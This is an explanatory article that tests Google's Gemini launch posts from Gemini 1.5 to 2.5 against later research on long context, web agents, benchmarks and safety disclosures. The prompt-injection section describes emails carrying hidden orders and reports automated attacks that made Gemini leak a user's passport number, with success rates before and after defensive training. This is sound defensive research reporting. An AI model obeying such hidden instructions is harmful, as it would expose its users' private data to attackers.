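# Google DeepMind's Gemini launch posts from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3, and the "agentic era"

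## What the launch posts are, and how Gemini 1.5 was presented in 2024

Gemini is the family of AI models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops and that Google sells and builds into its own products. Google introduces each generation with a launch post, published in full on its company blog, The Keyword, and also listed on the Google DeepMind blog. The signatories are Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; and, on later posts, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer. A post usually opens with a short note from Pichai, followed by claims about what the model can do, a passage on safety, and details of who can use the model and where.

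A launch post is partly an advertisement, and much of the evidence for its claims is in other documents. A model card is a short account of a model's training, limits, test results and safety evaluations. A technical report is longer and reads like a research paper. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, compares a family of models on capability and cost and covers their safety metrics. Since May 2024 Google DeepMind has also had a Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and commits the company to testing for them. A Frontier Safety Framework report gives the results of those tests for a particular model. Google DeepMind does not always publish these documents at launch, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks late.

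Google also labels how finished a release is. An experimental model is released for early testing, a preview is closer to the final product, and a generally available model is ready for customers to build on. The labels can overlap, and in one model table Google DeepMind gives the status as "Experimental, Preview".

By February 2024, readers had a particular reason to check Google's demonstrations. In December 2023, Google had promoted Gemini 1.0 with a video in which the model appeared to chat about live footage. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. Google later unlisted the video after an inquiry by a US advertising watchdog, which did not rule on the merits, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

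### The post of 15 February 2024

Pichai and Hassabis announced Gemini 1.5 in *Our next-generation model*, one week after Google had rolled out Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model. The first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was a mid-size model that roughly matched Ultra "while using less compute". It outperformed its direct predecessor, 1.0 Pro, on 87% of the benchmarks that Google uses in developing its language models. The post doesn't list those benchmarks, and it gives no individual scores and no scores for rival models. The 87% figure also doesn't measure how much better 1.5 Pro was, since a lead of one point on each of the benchmarks it won would have produced the same figure.

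Hassabis credited the savings to a design called Mixture-of-Experts. An ordinary Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, uses the whole network for every input. A Mixture-of-Experts model contains many smaller "expert" networks and is trained to send each input through only a few of them. For example, a layer that used two of its sixteen experts at a time would do about an eighth of the expert computation needed to run them all. (These numbers are illustrative; Google did not give its own in the post.) The model can therefore store a lot without using all of it at every step.

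The bigger news was the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Tokens are small units of input, such as part of a word or a piece of an image. Gemini 1.0 could handle 32,000 tokens. The standard window for 1.5 Pro was 128,000, but a limited group of developers and business customers could try 1 million in a private preview, and Google had tested up to 10 million in research. A million tokens is about 700,000 words, an hour of video or 11 hours of audio.

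In *What is a long context window?*, an explainer on The Keyword, Gartenberg (2024) quotes the researcher Nikolay Savinov as saying that the original plan was for a context window of 128,000 tokens and that he proposed a million to set the bar high. Savinov also said that 10 million tokens was already close to the thermal limit of Google's chips.

The demonstrations were all about reading. The model found details in the 402-page transcripts of the Apollo 11 mission, identified a scene in a 44-minute Buster Keaton film from a line drawing, and suggested changes to more than 100,000 lines of code. The post does not use the word "agent"; Google announced its "agentic era" with Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. In a companion post for developers, Google (2024) marked its demonstration videos as sped up, a clearer disclosure than viewers of the December 2023 video got. The demonstrations were still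 selected examples. Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI*, reported that Oriol Vinyals, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, had implied to journalists that Google might have picked them over less successful attempts. Vinyals also said the model made things up about as often as earlier Gemini models did, but gave no error rate.

### A record, and Sora a few hours later

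Pichai claimed "the longest context window of any large-scale foundation model yet". In the companion post, Google put the previous record for a publicly available model at 200,000 tokens, and Kahn identified the holder as Anthropic's Claude. The claim is fair for the preview, which few people could try, but the standard window of 128,000 tokens was smaller than what Claude's users already had.

Kahn described the release as a counter to OpenAI, which had announced a persistent memory for ChatGPT earlier that week. Unlike persistent memory, a long context window lets a model use a great deal of material only within one session, and 1.5 Pro kept nothing afterwards. Vinyals said that a user who supplied a dictionary for an obscure language and came back a month later would have to supply it again.

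Later on 15 February, the same day Google announced Gemini 1.5, OpenAI unveiled Sora, which turns a written description into up to 60 seconds of video (Android Authority, *OpenAI's new AI model transforms text into 60 second videos*, 2024). Hetzner (2024), in *AI just took another huge step*, wrote the next morning that Sora had put to rest any fear that OpenAI had lost its magic after briefly firing its chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November. Viewers could also judge Sora's clips in seconds, faster than they could establish whether a model had understood 700,000 words.

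### Finding one sentence in a million tokens

Hassabis gave two pieces of evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could use its long window. The more famous is the "needle in a haystack" test. A tester inserts a sentence stating an unrelated fact into a long text and asks the model about that fact, then repeats this at different depths and with texts of different lengths. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the sentence 99% of the time in inputs of up to 1 million tokens.

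A context window only limits how much text a model accepts. A model can accept a long text and still miss most of what it contains, particularly in the middle. A score of 99% rules out that failure.

The needle test shows little about what a model can do with a passage after finding it. The answer is a single sentence, so the model never has to combine facts from distant pages or detect a conflict between them. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a paper that tests models on book-length stories, adds that the planted sentence is unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to retrieve. The text always contains a needle, so a high score is not evidence that the model would report a missing answer.

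Another, subtler problem is that the question tends to repeat the needle's words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) found that about 90% of the question's words in the original test also occur in the needle, so a model can do well by matching words. The paper introduced a version with about 7% overlap. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. A harder variant asks about Saxony, the state containing Dresden.

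They tested 58 such question-and-needle pairs, hiding each needle at 26 positions in five haystacks of text stitched together from ten books, which makes 7,540 tests at each length. The base score below is each model's best performance on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, where the task is easy.

| Model | Base score | 1K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
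| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 86.4 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |

At 32,000 tokens, about 3% of the million tokens in the launch post, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed more than half of the needles. Still, of the twelve models in the study, only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than half of their base score at that length. Modarressi and colleagues also computed an "effective length", the longest text on which a model keeps at least 85% of its base score. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which by then had an advertised window of 2 million tokens, had an effective length of 2,000 tokens.

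The 85% threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would give a different length. A control experiment on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, gives better evidence that matching words matter. At 32,000 tokens, the model scored 98.5% when the question named the opera house directly, 56.2% with the Dresden type of question, and 25.9% with the Saxony type. The researchers then kept the harder questions but offered four names to choose from, so that the right name appeared in both the question and the text. The scores rose to 93.1% and 87.2%. Multiple choice also makes guessing easier, but random guessing among four names would average only 25%.

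### Learning Kalamang from a book

The second, more surprising piece of evidence was translation into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. A model's ability to translate it must therefore come mostly from the prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, as supplying a grammar book, a word list and 375 paired sentences. Hassabis wrote that 1.5 Pro, given a grammar manual, learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person learning from the same content.

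A day later, the researcher Machel Reid told Gartenberg that the prompt held the manual "and some examples of sentences", and the manual itself is full of examples. It is therefore unclear how much the model relied on the examples and how much it did what readers would naturally assume, which is to study the rules of the language and then apply them.

To find out, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro. They scored the translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's sequences of characters and words match those of a reference translation.

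| What the prompt contained | Prompt length (tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples did as well as the whole book for translation into English, at under a fifth of the length. The whole book led by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but the lead shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid the same examples out neatly with word-by-word glosses, which suggests that most of it did not come from the grammar. The grammar explanations on their own roughly doubled the score of an empty prompt. But Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict scores in both directions from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. This suggests that the explanations help because they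 happen to contain Kalamang words.

They also trained a small, conventional translation model on the examples, which took an hour on a single graphics chip. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, level with Gemini when given the entire book, but was clearly worse translating into English (28.6). They ran the Gemini tests on Flash, mainly because of cost, and Pro may have got more out of the explanations.

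Gemini 1.5 did learn to translate Kalamang from its prompt, which is a real achievement for a general-purpose system, but the evidence that it did so "at a similar level to a person" is much weaker. Aycock and colleagues point out that the original test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and that the human learner could have picked things up from the test itself. For the Gemini evaluation, Google had that same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rate both the model's translations and their own.

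### Long-context scores since then

Plain retrieval has become too easy to separate the best models, so newer tests make the text more confusing or the question harder. One, MRCR, asks a model to reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation full of near-identical requests. Two years after the 99% result, *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this harder test to compare retrieval in 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 84.96 over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 49.67 over lengths from 8,000 to a million. The average gives long inputs more weight, and its formula implies that the model averaged about 45 between 128,000 and a million tokens.

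In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks where the answer isn't stated in the text and has to be worked out, for instance by tracking balls under cups through a long series of swaps. At 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, were close to perfect on recall but often no better than a naive baseline on the cups task and two similar tracking tasks. The researchers had told the models not to write code, a restriction real users would have no reason to impose.

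In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked eight models whether a chain of citations connected two scientific papers, and included every necessary reference in the prompt. On chains of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, mostly by answering no. Tran and Saparov do not say this of the three Gemini models they tested. When asked to count all the papers connected to a starting point, four of the eight models got every question wrong.

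Gemini 4 is newer than any model in these three studies, and its scores are much higher on a related task. GraphWalks, in the description of *TrajLong* (2026), presents a network as a long list of links and asks, for example, for the points that a search outward from a starting point would reach. On its Gemini page in November 2026, Google DeepMind reported these results for inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens:

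| Model | GraphWalks score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% |

These are Google's own figures, and a list of links is tidier than a collection of papers. But to get 96% here, a model has to find many links and use each to decide where to look next, not just spot one odd sentence. That is much closer to what Google seemed to promise in its 2024 post.

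### Three paragraphs on safety

The safety passage in the Gemini 1.5 post is about 130 words long. Its first paragraph is a general assurance that Google's models undergo "extensive ethics and safety tests". In the second, Hassabis wrote that his teams had made 1.0 Ultra safer for a wider release and had developed new red-teaming techniques (ways of deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Only the third paragraph concerns 1.5 Pro. It lists two areas of evaluation, content safety and representational harms (roughly, demeaning or distorted portrayals of groups of people), and includes a promise of further tests for the new long-context abilities.

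The safety passage contains no results, so a reader cannot learn from it how often the model produced harmful content or whether the model did better or worse than Gemini 1.0. The post does link to a technical report, but at the end of the performance section, before the safety passage.

The promise of further tests deserves more attention than it got. A window of a million tokens gives an attacker much more room to hide a harmful instruction, like the needle in a needle-in-a-haystack test. Google was offering the long window to outside testers while it was still developing the tests for it. This was a limited preview, though, and one purpose of a preview is to find problems.

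Hassabis also wrote that Google had taken "the same approach to responsible deployment" as with Gemini 1.0. Gemini's existing models soon drew criticism on this point. In one much-discussed answer, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done society more harm. *Context Is Everything*, an article that covered both the new model and the controversy, praised the context window but judged Google's procedures for aligning its models with social values inadequate.

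The British government had recently set up an AI Safety Institute to test the most powerful models, but companies took part voluntarily and did not have to wait for its approval. Vinyals told journalists that Google was keeping its promises to governments about sharing safety information. Kahn reported that Vinyals did not say whether the institute had evaluated 1.5 Pro or any other Gemini model.

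## Gemini 2.0 and the "agentic era", December 2024

The Gemini 1.5 post did not use the word "agent", but three months later the word was in the headline of a large Gemini announcement. *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* (Hassabis, 2024), published on 14 May 2024 during Google's yearly developer conference, I/O, introduced Project Astra as a vision for the future of AI assistants. Hassabis wrote that Google DeepMind had always wanted to develop "universal AI agents that can be helpful in everyday life".

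Hassabis mostly described Astra seeing, hearing and remembering. The prototypes encoded video continuously, merged it with speech into one timeline of events, and stored the result for quick recall. He said the difficult engineering problem was replying fast enough for a conversation. He also wrote that a useful agent has to "take action", but he gave no example of Astra doing anything besides talking.

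### Who else was selling agents

By autumn 2024, a good part of the software industry was selling agents. Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, announced its agent technology in September. *Microsoft Strikes Back at Salesforce, Announces New AI Agents* (Shibu, 2024) reports that Microsoft followed on 21 October with ten agents for finance, sales and service work. Microsoft promised that its agents would "act on your behalf", and Pichai used nearly the same words seven weeks later.

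A day after Microsoft, Anthropic released something much closer to what Google would show in December. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta, open to any developer, in which Claude looks at a screen, moves the cursor, clicks and types. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone". On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9% from screenshots alone, or 22.0% when it could take more steps.

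Google's phrase "agentic era" was a small variation on what people in the business were already saying, and even the word "era" had a precedent. In October 2024, *Generative AI's Act o1*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, predicted a "new cohort of agentic applications". Machine Learning Times' reprint (2024) has the heading "The Agentic Reasoning Era Begins".

Hassabis told Axios that DeepMind had worked towards agents since its early days of teaching computers to play chess and Go, because those systems could plan and carry out actions to reach an objective. That's a fair account of the history, although a Go program has fixed rules and one clear goal, unlike a person's errands on the web.

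### The post of 11 December 2024

In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai defined agentic models as ones that can understand more about the world around you, think several steps ahead, and take action on your behalf, "with your supervision". 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 2.0 with agentic focus, coming to Gemini app* (2024) adds memory to the abilities Google expected of an agent. Pichai also said that Gemini 1.0 was about organizing and understanding information, while 2.0 was about making it much more useful.

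Signs of slowing progress were another reason to look beyond better answers. In Axios' *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI* (2024), Hassabis said there was "evidence of diminishing returns I think across the industry" from making language models larger, partly because companies were running out of new text to train them on. He still thought the gains were worthwhile. But if the next model's raw ability was going to improve less, giving it a browser and a code editor was one way to make it noticeably more useful.

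Google's main release that day was a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the successor to the fast, cheap 1.5 Flash. Google released an experimental version to developers and a chat version of it to all users of the Gemini app on the web. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that it beat the larger 1.5 Pro "on key benchmarks, at twice the speed", which leaves open whether it did so on others. The model could also produce images and speech, but only early-access partners got those features at first. The most agent-like feature that paying customers could use immediately was Deep Research, which explores a topic and compiles a report in the Gemini app.

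The rest were prototypes, for selected testers or for demonstration:

- **Project Astra** could now use Google Search, Lens and Maps, remember up to ten minutes of a session, and switch between languages. A small group would soon test it on prototype glasses.
- **Project Mariner** operated a web browser.
- **Jules** worked on code stored on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share their projects. It could take a reported problem, plan a fix and carry it out under a developer's direction.
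- **Game agents** watched the screen of a video game and suggested what to do next.

Pichai's definition fits some of these better than others. Mariner and Jules carried out tasks for their users. The game agents gave players advice but didn't play for them, and Astra was still mainly a conversational assistant, now with better tools for looking things up.

### How Mariner works, and what 83.5% meant

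Users gave Mariner a task through an experimental Chrome extension. The system read the screen both as pixels and as page elements such as text, code, images and forms. It could type, scroll or click, but only in the active tab. It asked the user to confirm before certain sensitive steps, such as a purchase.

He, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe one such loop in *WebVoyager*, for a research agent they built. At each step, the software takes a screenshot, numbers the buttons and text boxes, and sends the picture to a model. The model writes a thought and then one action, such as clicking box 12. The software performs the action and repeats the process until the model gives an answer or runs out of steps. An early mistake can therefore send all the later steps to the wrong page.

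He and colleagues also built WebVoyager, the benchmark behind Google's headline figure. It has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking, BBC News and Google Flights. In a typical task, the agent has to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. The researchers rewrote some tasks from an older dataset, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more, and checked the results by hand. They left out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), so the benchmark is a poor measure of how well agents handle email, banking or anything else behind a password.

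Mariner scored 83.5%, which Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called state of the art for a single agent. This was a quick improvement on the research agent's 59.1% at the start of the year. Mariner still failed about one task in six, and the two men wrote that it was slow and not always accurate. They did not say who or what had graded it. This matters because He and colleagues found that their automatic grader, a GPT-4V model, agreed with people 85.3% of the time, so a grader of that kind would be wrong nearly as often as Mariner failed.

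Four months later, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a deliberately simple agent could solve 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. The agent typed a query into Google Search, opened a result, and checked whether the answer was there, doing nothing else on the site. If Mariner solved every task that this agent could, it must still have solved about two thirds of the others to reach 83.5%, which is respectable but less impressive than the headline figure.

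They then built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people grade six agents on it. They told the agents not to use Google Search.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

The reported WebVoyager scores for Operator and Browser Use were both close to 90%. The drop comes partly from harder tasks, which isn't a fault in the old scores, but generous grading also seems to have raised those scores. In the new study, WebVoyager's automatic grading method, using GPT-4o, agreed with human graders only about 74% of the time, largely because it accepted final answers that the agents had made up.

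Xue and colleagues did not test Mariner, and its score on the harder test can't be reliably estimated from WebVoyager, because two agents with similar WebVoyager scores were 31 points apart on the harder test. Later that year, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covered 22 runs on the same 300 tasks, pairing various models with SeeAct or Browser Use. The best run, with GPT-5, reached 42.3% and cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40.0% and cost $1,577. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, but a buyer in December 2024 who took Mariner's 83.5% on WebVoyager to mean that it could handle most of their online tasks would have been badly misled.

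### "Building responsibly in the agentic era"

The safety section has that title and is more than twice as long as the safety passage in the Gemini 1.5 post. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu described their approach as "exploratory and gradual", which fits the decision to limit Mariner and Astra to trusted testers.

Some of the measures would apply to any model. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Committee helped identify risks. Google also used Gemini 2.0 itself to help with red teaming. It had previously used AI to detect risks, and now had it generate new evaluations and training data to counter them. Google would also keep testing and training the model on images and audio.

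The passages on Astra and Mariner are more interesting because the risks come from the agents' abilities. A user who points a camera around the house may accidentally show Astra a bank statement, so Google was exploring safeguards and had made sessions easy to delete. It was also researching how to stop agents from taking unintended actions. With Mariner, Google was worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model obeys them when it reads the text. Google was training Mariner to prioritize the user's instructions over any it found in what it read.

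Naming these risks was an improvement on February. But the section has no test results, and Google had not published a model card for 2.0 Flash, so a reader couldn't tell how often Mariner followed hidden instructions. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu first wrote, plausibly, that they were "working to ensure" that the model learned to resist them, but in the next sentence they wrote, "This prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts". That stronger claim needed evidence, and Google DeepMind's own researchers soon published evidence against it.

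### Prompt injection, measured

A language model receives the user's request and the material it has fetched as one stream of text, and it does not perfectly separate instructions from data. Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise new emails, and one of them contains an order to forward private messages to a stranger. If Gemini has access to a "send email" function, it can forward those messages, whereas a model that can only write might produce an odd summary.

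Shi, Lin and colleagues tested such attacks on Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025). They used automated methods that repeatedly revise a malicious text based on the model's responses. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, at least one of three methods succeeded on over 70% of test cases in every setting. Creating a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

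For Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of successful attacks and trained the model on safe responses to them. The table shows the share of test cases in which an attack made the Flash version of each model reveal a user's passport number. TAP and Actor-Critic write their attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random tokens.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
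|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average. The calendar columns are the most informative, because the team had kept the calendar function out of the training data. The training clearly carried over to that function against random tokens, but hardly at all against TAP.

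The new model did much better on a simpler test. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues wrote that this result alone would have led them to the wrong conclusion, since a real attacker can adapt to the new model. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, which is a problem for Google because its agents depend on that skill.

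These experiments used email and calendar functions, not Mariner's browser, and tested the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products. Shi and colleagues consider such safeguards necessary because training alone can't fully solve the problem. The figures therefore overstate the danger to an ordinary Gemini user, but they are still hard to reconcile with the word "prevents".

### OpenAI's twelve days

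Google launched Gemini 2.0 on Wednesday 11 December 2024, during a series of daily OpenAI announcements. On 4 December, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would present a launch or demonstration every weekday for twelve days, starting the next morning, as iClarified's *OpenAI Teases '12 Days of OpenAI' Starting Tomorrow* (2024) reported. On 11 December, the fifth day, OpenAI presented ChatGPT in Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, and Apple (2024) released the software the same day. BGR's *Google launches Gemini 2.0, its biggest AI upgrade to date* (2024) took the overlap as a sign of how competitive the race was, although Google may have settled on its date before Altman announced his.

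The next day, OpenAI added video to ChatGPT's voice mode, so people could talk to it about what their phone's camera was showing. This announcement was more awkward for Google because the feature was very close to Astra, which Google had first shown in May and was still testing.

Pichai sounded more worried in private than in his launch note. At a strategy meeting on 18 December, he told staff that 2025 would be critical, that "the stakes are high", and that Google needed to move faster. Ma (2024) reported the remarks from audio obtained by CNBC in *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and ‘stay scrappy’*. Pichai saw momentum in the Gemini app but said there was work to do "to close the gap and establish a leadership position there as well". He said scaling the app for consumers would be the biggest focus of 2025. The Gemini app was not among the seven Google products with 2 billion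 users each that he had mentioned in his launch note.

### What became of the prototypes

Google brought Astra's abilities to the public through Gemini Live, the voice mode of the Gemini app, which gained camera and screen sharing in 2025. It released Jules under its own name, first as a public beta in May 2025 and then in full that August, a few months before launching a second coding tool, Antigravity.

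Mariner did not last as long. Google opened it to American subscribers of its most expensive AI plan in May 2025. They could rate each finished task from its log and choose which data Google used for training, according to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*. A year later, Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reported that Google was closing it down and moving many of its features into other Gemini products and the Gemini API, which developers use to access the models.

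## Gemini 2.5, thinking models and the late safety report, 2025

Koray Kavukcuoglu announced the next generation on 25 March 2025 in *Gemini 2.5*. The post introduced one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which he called a "thinking model" and Google's most intelligent model. He mentioned agents only briefly, writing that Google would build thinking into all its models, partly to support "even more capable, context-aware agents".

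### How a thinking model works

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. Earlier Gemini models began their answer straight away, so a hard question got no more computation before the first word than an easy question of the same length. A thinking model writes intermediate reasoning first. It can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, and everything it has written becomes input for the next step. According to Google's technical report, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, this stage can take up to tens of thousands of passes. The model controls how long it thinks, but developers can set a "thinking budget" in tokens to save money.

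Google trains the models to do this with reinforcement learning. Roughly, the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring reasoning more likely. A program can grade maths problems with known answers, or code that has to pass certain tests. For less clear-cut tasks, Google uses another model as the grader. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write out the ideal reasoning. However, a grader that checks only the final answer will also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

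OpenAI had released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Google followed in December with an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. With Gemini 2.5, Google made thinking part of the main model.

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.0%. Some of that gain came from Google's improvements to the underlying model. But when Google tested the same model with different thinking budgets, its accuracy in maths, science and coding rose with the budget.

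### The claims and Google's own table

According to the post's subtitle, 2.5 Pro "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Kavukcuoglu included a table of rival models, and three weeks later Google published the comparison as text in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3-mini | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grok 3 Beta |
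|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.8 | 14.0 | 6.4 | 8.9 | – |
| GPQA diamond (science) | 84.0 | 79.7 | 71.4 | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 86.7 | 86.5 | – | 49.5 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 70.4 | 74.1 | – | – | 70.6 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 68.6 | 60.4 | 44.9 | 64.9 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 63.8 | 49.3 | 38.0 | 70.3 | – |
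| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.9 | 13.8 | 62.5 | – | 43.6 |

Kavukcuoglu correctly called Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam the best result among models without tools. The nearest rival, o3-mini, scored almost five points lower, on a version without the picture questions. The condition about tools matters because web search helps a lot on this test. By June, Google's Deep Research agent, built on 2.5 Pro, had reached 26.9%.

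He claimed a lead in maths and science "without test-time techniques that increase cost, like majority voting", where a model answers many times and the most common answer is used. That is accurate too, but the lead over o3-mini on AIME 2025, an exam with 30 problems, was 0.2 points, which is hard to call meaningful. Grok 3 Beta scored 93.3% on the same exam with multiple attempts.

Kavukcuoglu's claim that 2.5 Pro was "leading on common coding, math and science benchmarks" is wrong about coding, because the model led on only one of the three coding tests in Google's table. He called SWE-bench Verified the industry standard and gave 2.5 Pro's score of 63.8%, but he didn't claim first place or mention that Claude had 70.3%. A reader who skipped the table would probably have assumed that Google was ahead.

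That 63.8% also came from what he called a "custom agent setup". Google explained in the model card that the model made several attempts at a fix and then judged which was best. This increases cost, and he had excluded techniques of that sort when he compared maths scores. The gap with Claude is approximate because companies used different setups for this benchmark, but it did grow. In the *Gemini 2.5* technical report that June, the newer 2.5 Pro scored 67.2% with multiple attempts, against 80.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

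Kavukcuoglu also promised "strong performance" across the million-token context window. On MRCR, the test built from near-identical requests in a long conversation, the model scored 83.1% at a million tokens. On a harder version in the June report, it scored 16.4% at that length, not far above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 12.1%.

The same weakness appeared when the model worked as an agent. Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, livestreamed 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. It finished the game after 813 hours, and a second run, with a fixed setup, took about half as long. But Zhang's software had to supply much of the screen's content as text. Once the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

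### First place on LMArena

The post's most prominent claim was that 2.5 Pro had gone straight to first place on LMArena "by a significant margin". On this site, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena then fits a statistical model, called Bradley-Terry, to the votes. Each AI model gets a score R, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, the formula is:

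P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

On LMArena, two models with equal scores should each win half of their contests, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%. In June 2025, 2.5 Pro led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 122 points, which implies that it would win about two votes in three. Kavukcuoglu did not say how big his "significant margin" was, but he explained that the site measures human preferences and reasonably took the result as a sign of "high-quality style".

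A month later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking favoured a few large companies. They examined data from 2 million contests and 243 models. They disclosed that several of them worked for Cohere, a competitor of Google whose models also appear on the site.

Their main complaint was about private testing. LMArena let companies test unreleased versions of a model and then publish a score only for the version they chose. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and named Google among the companies that had benefited most from the practice. Any score based on a limited number of votes includes some luck, so if a company tests 27 equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be too high.

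Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. Companies can train on this data. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer could test private versions, that it had published the policy in March 2024, and that large companies submit more models because they make more. By its own analysis, picking the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage would fade as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so a gain there doesn't show a gain with human voters.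 But it agreed to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions at once.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the weaker scores. In its longer reply, LMArena estimated the effect at 11 points but still did not agree to publish the hidden scores. If that estimate is about right, private testing could decide a close race for first place but could not explain Google's progress since Gemini 1.5. The effect of the data advantage is harder to estimate.

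### Five months of questions about safety testing

Kavukcuoglu's post has no safety section. The Gemini 2.0 post three months earlier had a long one, and the Gemini 1.5 post had three paragraphs on safety. Google also didn't publish a model card with 2.5 Pro.

Google had labelled the model "experimental", but within days made it available to all users of the free Gemini app. TIME put the number of users in the hundreds of millions and quoted Google's explanation that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

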